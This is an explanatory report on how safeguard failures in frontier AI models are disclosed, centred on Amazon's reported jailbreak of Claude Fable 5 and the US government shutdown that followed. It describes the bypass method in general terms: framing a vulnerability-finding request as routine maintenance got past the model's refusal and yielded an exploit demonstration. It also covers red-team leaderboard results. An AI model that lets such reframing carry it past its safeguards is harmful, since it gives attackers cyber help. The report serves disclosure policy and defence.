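# Disclosure of safeguard failures in frontier AI models by cloud partners, investors and outside testers

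## What is a safeguard failure, and what does it mean to disclose one responsibly?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that helps a programmer with debugging could also help someone break into a computer network, so developers add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A safeguard failure occurs when the model helps with a harmful task despite these measures.

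People outside the developer find many of these failures. Some are academics with no tie to the company. Others host the model on their own cloud computers, own part of the developer, or are paid to test the model. Disclosure involves deciding whom to tell, in what order and how soon. The stakes can be high. In June 2026, findings from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, preceded a US government order that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

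Computer security specialists have spent almost four decades working out how to report dangerous flaws, and most proposals for AI draw on that experience. Parts of it carry over well, but others rest on assumptions about software that do not hold for AI models.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers stack several kinds of safeguard because each will sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around that model. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. It also limits access. Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

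Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some benign ones, so someone has to choose how strict to make them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and blocks the ambiguous and harmful ones. It also blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but frustrates more honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

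A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks expose much more than others. Suppose a film studio runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a film ends, and the studio also blocks every question about a film's last half hour as a safety margin. A phrasing that gets the chatbot to describe a costume from the final scene gets past only the safety margin, and Anthropic would call it minor. A phrasing that reveals the ending of one film but fails on all the others is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a phrasing that a user can add to a question about any film and get the ending every time.

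Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ slightly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few prompts. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that works on several dozen hacking requests, but not on all of them and not on chemistry, is hard to classify under these definitions, and two people can label it differently in good faith.

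### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a reporting tool for AI, defines four terms. A flaw, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say "hazard", and security professionals say "vulnerability", usually about threats to software.

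A jailbreak that a researcher discovers and keeps private is therefore a flaw, and in security language a vulnerability. If a criminal uses it to do damage, the result is an incident. But a policy violation alone is also enough for an incident, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. Read literally, the definition could count even a careful test as an incident.

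The wide sense of "flaw" comes from *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024). Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee wanted a word for problems, such as bias, that fall outside the accepted meaning of "vulnerability", and they defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Developers therefore need to state what a model is for, because otherwise a finder has little to measure its behaviour against.

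### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Someone who finds a hole in a piece of software has two bad options. Publishing at once warns users, but it also informs attackers before a repair exists. Keeping quiet leaves the maker free to ignore the problem until somebody less friendly finds it. Coordinated disclosure, which many people call responsible disclosure, is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and makers, describes the process in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. In simplified form it runs as follows:

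1. Private report. The finder gives the maker enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the maker is hard to reach, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Confirmation. The maker checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against other work.
3. Fix. The maker develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, and the person who reported the problem can confirm that it works.
4. Embargo. From the report onwards, everyone who knows the details keeps them from the public. Leaks become more likely as more parties join and as time passes.
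5. Publication. The parties publish advisories that describe the problem and the remedy, and users install the fix.

Throughout the disclosure process, participants ask what they should do and, in CERT/CC's words, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know anything. CERT/CC does not claim to have a formula that minimises harm in every case, and it describes disclosure as a "wicked problem", one with incomplete and contradictory requirements.

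In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the worm led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November. DARPA (1988), the US defence research agency behind the team, announced it a month later, with a coordination centre (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that CERT/CC has since taken in reports, brokered fixes among the affected companies and arranged embargoes, so that no single maker can suppress a finding indefinitely.

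Deadlines make the arrangement effective. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard. Before publication, CERT/CC may share details with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, including makers whose products are not vulnerable. It may also share them with operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk. If the maker never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the product, then publishes.

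Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, long allowed 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it before publishing a flaw. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the end of that scheme in November 2026. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for installation, and the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It made these changes because attackers with language models find the same flaws sooner and can work out from a patch, almost at once, how to attack anyone who has not installed it. It is lowering the limit in stages because software makers warned that an abrupt cut would expose unfixed flaws, and that some makers might give up on deadlines they could not meet.

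Anthropic reached a similar conclusion three days later about the flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If the software's maker does not respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days. These terms apply to bugs that Anthropic reports to others and do not cover how to report a jailbreak of Claude.

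Disclosure can also happen in stages. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would begin publishing, within about a week of each report, the company and product concerned and the date the deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details private. The public can therefore know that a problem exists well before anyone explains how to exploit it, which matters a good deal for jailbreaks.

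### Where AI models fit the software process badly

Whether AI needs its own rules is an open question. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, describe the view that a failure's outcome matters more than its mechanism, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This seems right for leaks and hijacked accounts, but jailbreaks are harder to fit into this view. One of Google's reasons for rejecting them, quoted in the study, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The usual software attack harms someone who uses the product, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the victim may be someone who has never used the model.

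Safeguard failures are also harder to confirm. A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, but a language model may refuse a prompt several times and then comply. Longpre and colleagues note that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. They add that most consumer models run on the developer's computers, where users may not see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a problem once the developer has changed something. In a policy that Piao and colleagues examined, Meta excludes some AI reports on the grounds that the problems cannot be reproduced consistently. A finder can partly meet that objection by reporting the number of attempts and successes, the model version and the product used. Participants in a red-teaming event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference did roughly this. They received a description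 of the model's intent and scope and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Safeguard failures are also hard to fix completely. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from training data, and no learned boundary is right everywhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that patches for machine-learning systems in general often fix a vulnerability only partly and make the system perform worse. For example, Anthropic says the new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

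Defences can still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's position that fixing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary effort, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Some developers' safeguards also hold up much better than others'. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave heads, describes a July 2026 test of four models under identical conditions. It reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each. But the test covered only one set of methods and one budget, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

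The software rule "publish after the fix" is ambiguous for AI safeguards because a fix may be only partial. A developer can update a classifier on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, which is an advantage over ordinary software. But the update may block the reported prompt and miss a close variant, and publishing the method would then still help attackers. A fixed deadline for publication does not remove that risk, but it does stop a developer from using the lack of a perfect fix as a reason to keep the failure secret indefinitely.

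A single jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres for AI partly for this reason. When software products share a flaw, a common component often shows which ones are affected. With AI models, somebody usually has to try the technique on each one, and few finders do. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reports often go to a single company and that reporters do not check whether others share the weakness. Telling only the first developer leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them means sharing the details under embargo with a longer list of companies that compete with one another.

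The last difficulty is deciding whether a failure has occurred. The same output can serve attack or defence, as when a list of a program's weaknesses helps an attacker exploit them or the program's owner repair them. Anthropic therefore has a category for ambiguous requests, and a model that answers one may have breached its safeguards without giving anyone dangerous help. The method in the Amazon report got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls this routine defensive work, but the US government treated it as grounds for intervention.

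### Who the finders are

Longpre and colleagues arrange evaluators by independence, from in-house staff through contractors to independent third parties. Cloud partners and investors have no obvious place on that scale. They are outside the developer but have conflicts of interest, and the paper counts freedom from such conflicts among the benefits of third parties. Sorting finders by their tie to the developer shows this difference and how unequal their access is. In the table, a bounty is a reward that a developer pays for a reported flaw, and an NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids the finder to disclose the flaw.

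| Finder | Tie to the developer | Whom the finder can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Hosts the model and resells access, often while investing | The developer's engineers and executives, and potentially government officials |
| Investor | Owns part of the developer | The developer's management |
| Business customer | Pays for access and builds products on the model | Support staff at the developer or the cloud partner |
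| Paid tester | Tests under contract | The developer's safety team, and others if the contract allows |
| Government institute | Tests by agreement, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do | The developer and its own government |
| Bounty hunter | Earns rewards for findings | The developer's bounty programme, often under an NDA |
| Unpaid academic | None | A public reporting channel if one exists, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or the public |

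Getting through to a developer does not guarantee that it will act. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release and knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies still contest how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

One organisation can also appear in several rows, as Amazon does. CERT/CC expects people to play more than one role, and it advises makers to presume that anyone who reports a problem is benevolent. In software that presumption is fairly safe, because the maker can usually run the demonstration and check the claim. But a jailbreak may take many attempts to reproduce, and experts may still disagree about whether the output was dangerous. Until they agree, the recipient has to rely more on the finder's judgement, even if the finder has money at stake.

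## What happened when Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

Published accounts largely agree that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first and US officials soon afterwards, and that the government issued an order that took the model offline a day after those officials heard. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the two companies, many of whom had a reason to blame someone else. Amazon's public comment at the time was two sentences long.

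### Project Glasswing and the June releases

On 7 April 2026, two months before the jailbreak, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. The company gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and decided not to release it to the public. *Impact of AI Frontier Models on the Telecommunications Industry*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, lists Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, among the twelve US launch partners. The partners would find and patch holes in their own software before hackers did, according to *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan's (2026) reconstruction for Fortune.

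About 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies. The next expansion damaged relations with the government. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China.

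Anthropic cut off the company's access days before the June order, but accounts differ on whether it did so under threat. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. A source close to Anthropic, also quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), said Anthropic revoked access without any such threat.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the government was already considering the controls when it received Amazon's report. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the Post's story makes Amazon's tip look like the final trigger rather than the underlying cause. The Post itself disclosed the connection.

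On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic itself says the government explicitly approved the release. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The testing was voluntary, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say officials had told Anthropic its release would be the order's first test case.

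### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

While stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting it that, according to their own documentation, bypassed its safeguards and produced information an attacker could use. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, but no one has given the date or time of that notice. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had decided to test the safeguards. Anthropic may have had the finding for two days before the government heard of it, or for only a few hours.

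On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the vulnerability on a call with White House officials. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune that the call was already scheduled and was about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to take the matter to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy described the Fable jailbreak to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

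Bessent was a natural person to tell. He had led the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks could endanger the financial system. He had also worked with the White House chief of staff to rebuild relations with Anthropic, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A source in that article says Bessent was the first official to hear about the jailbreak, but in another account White House staff heard first and sent Jassy to him.

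Amazon shared its report with officials that night, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The same sources say at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Friday 12 June is the best-documented day of the affair, though the two sides describe its first half differently.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event | Whose account |
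|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and fail to persuade it to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| Before the letter | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction, phones Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that export controls are coming | A US official, to Axios |
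| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| That night | Amodei calls back, having realised that the models will have to go offline, and Lutnick replies that this is the goal | A US official, to Axios |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the government sent the letter. Sources close to Anthropic describe calls with officials after the ultimatum but do not say how long they lasted. The administration official said that hours of talks took place early in the day. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the 1 pm call was the first warning, which conflicts with the official's account.

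Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Bessent and other officials made the government's decision and Trump approved it soon afterwards.

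### The 19 days offline

Amazon's role became public on Saturday 13 June, when The Information, a technology news site, reported Jassy's calls. The same day, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, gave the government's account of events on X. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

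By Sunday, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Quartz (2026) named Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, and Logan Graham among them. Officials planned meetings for them at the Commerce Department on Monday, as well as sessions with the CIA and with the White House science adviser about following the executive order. By Tuesday 16 June, the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

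Outside the talks, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gathered signatures for an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. About 100 people had signed by Monday. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatures on Tuesday. On Wednesday Trump and Amodei were in the same room at the G7 summit in France. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the administration and Anthropic were working on a deal to restore the models and write a framework for judging future jailbreaks.

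Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations by then, according to Herrera and Nolan. But Anthropic says it reviewed the report and its evidence with Amazon and other partners in the second half of June, and that Amazon is among the companies now drafting the framework.

The work in Washington centred on a new classifier to block the reported technique. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. The official said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, and that Anthropic had to make more. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to block one technique, but each is a disputing party's description of CAISI's findings.

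The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, the model Amazon had jailbroken, because the government accepted a known list of American users sooner than it accepted a new classifier. Lutnick's department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Glasswing partners abroad were also still waiting for Mythos 5.

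### What each party says happened

Sacks gave the most detailed version of the administration's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government disclosed a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. In his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei said it was not serious and declined, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

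Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have been imposed if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

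The administration's version contains a reasonable argument. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was safe to sell only because of its safeguards. Amazon had relevant expertise and money invested in Anthropic, so when it reported that those safeguards had failed, an official could sensibly want the model offline while someone checked.

Anthropic set out its position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order. It said that the letter did not specify the national security concern and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, that other public models could do the same, and that a recall on these grounds would stop every developer from releasing anything. Sources close to the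 company added that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take the models down, and that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem.

The complaint about missing detail is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order and had checked the findings against other models. The government may have handed over very little, but by Friday Anthropic knew enough to argue about the technique on its merits. A source at the company told Axios that it did so in its calls with officials.

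The two sides largely agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it did so only when an order forced it to. They conflict over whether officials also offered the choice of fixing the problem and whether Amodei turned that down. Sacks says that officials made the offer and Amodei refused it. The Anthropic source who described the 1 pm call to Axios mentioned only a demand to take the models down. No recording or note of the calls is public. A complete fix was unlikely within 90 minutes, since the eventual one took more than two weeks to satisfy the government. A temporary pause was possible, so the officials' complaint is stronger on that point. An executive who believes a finding is trivial may say "this is not a real issue" as a technical opinion, and an official may hear it as a refusal.

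Amazon's statement does not closely match either account. A spokesperson said that, "as a leading cloud provider", Amazon often hears from governments that want its counsel on security risks, and that it does not share details of those discussions. Amazon gave this statement to several outlets and repeated it to GeekWire on Monday 15 June. It neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy spoke to anyone about Fable, and it described itself as a cloud provider without mentioning its investment in Anthropic.

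People familiar with Amazon gave Fortune a fuller account. They said Jassy raised the issue on a call about something else and did not single out any developer. This account is flattering to Amazon, and nobody has confirmed it on the record. If it is accurate, Jassy warned about every frontier developer, but the government's order named only one.

### What is still in dispute

It is unclear whether the government asked Amazon to test Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which an unnamed source said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's statement about governments seeking its counsel is consistent with that. However, Sacks's description of a partner that "came forward" and the story of the unrelated phone call suggest that Amazon was not asked. The accounts may still be compatible, because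 officials could have invited general feedback without requesting a test, or could have started asking only after Jassy spoke. The answer affects whether Amazon's action counts as advice given at the government's request or as a decision to escalate a finding about a business partner.

The role of the other companies is even less clear. Axios reported that at least five of them called officials. Fox Business went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Reuters, in a story carried as Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), said only that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns. None of these reports names the other companies. If six teams had each broken the safeguards separately, that would be strong evidence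 of a real weakness, but calls from five executives who were worried after hearing about Amazon's finding would add almost nothing to it. On 12 June, Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak, which fits the second possibility better, but Anthropic could not know everything that officials had heard.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. A day later, Fortune summarised the suspicion as being that such a group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, does not say that.

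The difference matters because a jailbreak that hostile actors already had would justify urgent action, whereas changing Fable's safeguards could not stop people from reaching Mythos by another route. The source may have meant the SK Telecom affair, or an incident in April when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. So far, nobody has produced public evidence that an attacker used Amazon's technique.

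Sacks wrote that it was wrong to link the June order to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

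Other officials were less careful to separate them. One told the same outlet that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", that some colleagues had argued for giving it a chance, and that "they screwed us". This suggests that the company's reputation affected how officials heard its objections on Friday, but it does not show that they wanted a pretext. They said they singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would also have to go through the government. Events partly support this explanation, since by early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 during daily technical talks with the government.

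The administration's explanation also changed. In the first report of the order, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A day later, Sacks said the controls could be lifted once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. In the official's account, the government was concerned about the model's power and Amazon's report was mainly what prompted it to act, whereas in Sacks's account the problem was the jailbreak itself. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which supports Sacks's account, although by then the government had also had almost three weeks to prepare.

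It is also unclear how thoroughly officials checked Amazon's claim before acting on it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". Those tests could have taken place on Thursday night or the following week. If officials had not reproduced the jailbreak by 5:21 pm on Friday, they ordered the restrictions based on Amazon's report and whatever the other callers told them.

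The last dispute concerns Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic privately gave her the report and asked for her opinion, which she published on 15 June. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* called the order "misguided". She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The administration nevertheless regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, praised her analysis, which did not help her standing with the administration.

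Kahn read the Axios report as suggesting that Moussouris's involvement might have prompted the controls. Axios says the irritation came after the models had gone offline and "added fuel to the fire". Moussouris's wording implies that she had the report before the order or at about the same time, so officials could have known of her role earlier, but no source says they did. Her review probably soured the talks that followed, but there is no good evidence that it caused the order.

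Outsiders have had little chance to judge the report. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, although Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence also described its contents to the Wall Street Journal that weekend. Anthropic's account of 30 June summarises the report without reproducing it. Most public information about Amazon's finding therefore comes from Anthropic, whose product failed, and from an expert Anthropic chose.

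### How the order of notice compares with ordinary disclosure

According to Fortune, Amazon first reported the jailbreak privately to Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure prescribes. It then moved much faster than is usual for software flaws, where disclosure deadlines are 45 or 90 days. If Amazon started testing when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy described the finding to officials.

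Those deadlines apply to publication, however, not to a private call to a Treasury Secretary. Even CERT/CC warns some outsiders early, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and a government that tests AI models and worries about attacks on banks could reasonably expect the same. Telling it within days was unusual but not clearly improper.

The bigger difference from software disclosure was what the recipient could do with the information. A power company that gets early warning of a software flaw can protect its own network, whereas the US government could take the product away from every user, and did so while Anthropic still disputed that the finding was serious. Anthropic had examined the report by Friday and rated it as minor. Officials rejected that assessment, and there was no neutral coordinator between them and the company, as there is for software flaws.

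The technique did not stay secret for long either. Anthropic described it in general terms on the evening of the order. Three days later, and more than a week before the government lifted any restriction, Moussouris published the wording of the two key prompts. She considered them ordinary defensive requests that gave attackers nothing, and nobody could try them on Fable 5 while it was offline. A finder who considered the same prompts dangerous would have said that she published them before a fix. It is not on record whether Amazon agreed to let Anthropic share its report with her.

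Acting quickly is easier to justify for a hosted model than for software that users must patch themselves, because the developer can switch the model off. Anthropic could do this with Fable 5 within five hours of the letter. If there had been proof that a hostile group was already using the jailbreak, even two days would have seemed generous. Without that proof, the case for going to the government so soon depended on how dangerous the finding was. Amazon and Anthropic do not appear to have agreed on that, or on how long Anthropic would have to respond, before Jassy raised the finding with the White House.

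## How serious was the reported failure, and who can judge?

Amazon's researchers gave code containing security flaws to Fable 5. The model refused when they asked it outright to look for flaws but helped when they described the work as ordinary maintenance, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. The dispute is about whether an attacker would have gained anything from this.

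### What the technique produced

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert whom Anthropic asked for an opinion, describes the experiment in Luta Security's post. The researchers used open-source software with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the same requests to Mythos and to Opus, a less capable Anthropic model. They then had to carry out several more steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

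Moussouris concludes that no safeguard failed. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers helping them do this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. She also argues that no developer could remove this ability without making its model worse at repairing software, and that many foreign and open-weight models will match Fable and Mythos within months.

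Anthropic mentions the exploit demonstration and Moussouris does not, but they may be describing the same output. A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also demonstrate an attack. Anthropic called the output "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description fits the flaw-finding better than the demonstration, because Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's safeguards, published when the model returned in July, lists exploit development among the activities the company wants the model to refuse.

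Anthropic's better argument is that an attacker did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get these particular results. It gave the report's tasks to other models and says that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It lists eight: those three, GPT-5.4, and the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

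The tests have two weaknesses. Anthropic ran them itself and gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, and the tasks were too easy to show which model was most capable. The results suggest that Amazon's examples gave an attacker almost no help, but they do not show what the same technique would have obtained from Fable 5 if the code had contained a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

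### The case that any bypass matters

David Sacks and Fox Business' sources described a much worse failure, a way to reach Mythos's cyber abilities, but offered no technical evidence. In public, the administration relied largely on who had made the report. CNAS quotes the administration as calling the source a "highly credible trusted partner".

Officials could still have been right to worry, even if every output in the report was harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presents this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026) but rejects it. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the argument goes, the worrying part is that it got out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a phrasing that defeats the safeguards on easy code might also defeat them on hard code.

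Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning for many other AI failures but thinks that nothing went wrong here, because the model fixed code as it was supposed to. He adds that an attacker would still have to find the original weakness from the repaired file and build the attack, and that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 offer the same starting point. It is doubtful that nothing went wrong, since Fable 5 had refused the direct request and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass, though a borderline one. The extra work is also less of an obstacle now that language models can turn a patch into an attack almost at once. That concern is one reason Project Zero shortened its deadlines.

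The bear argument also has a weakness, because every model's safeguards can be defeated somehow. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If any bypass justified a recall, no developer could keep a model on sale. Officials therefore needed to know how far this bypass went.

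Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that would answer the question:

1. Choose real, valuable software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask someone who does not know where the flaw is to attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique.
3. Have others attempt the same attack using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.
4. Compare the results.

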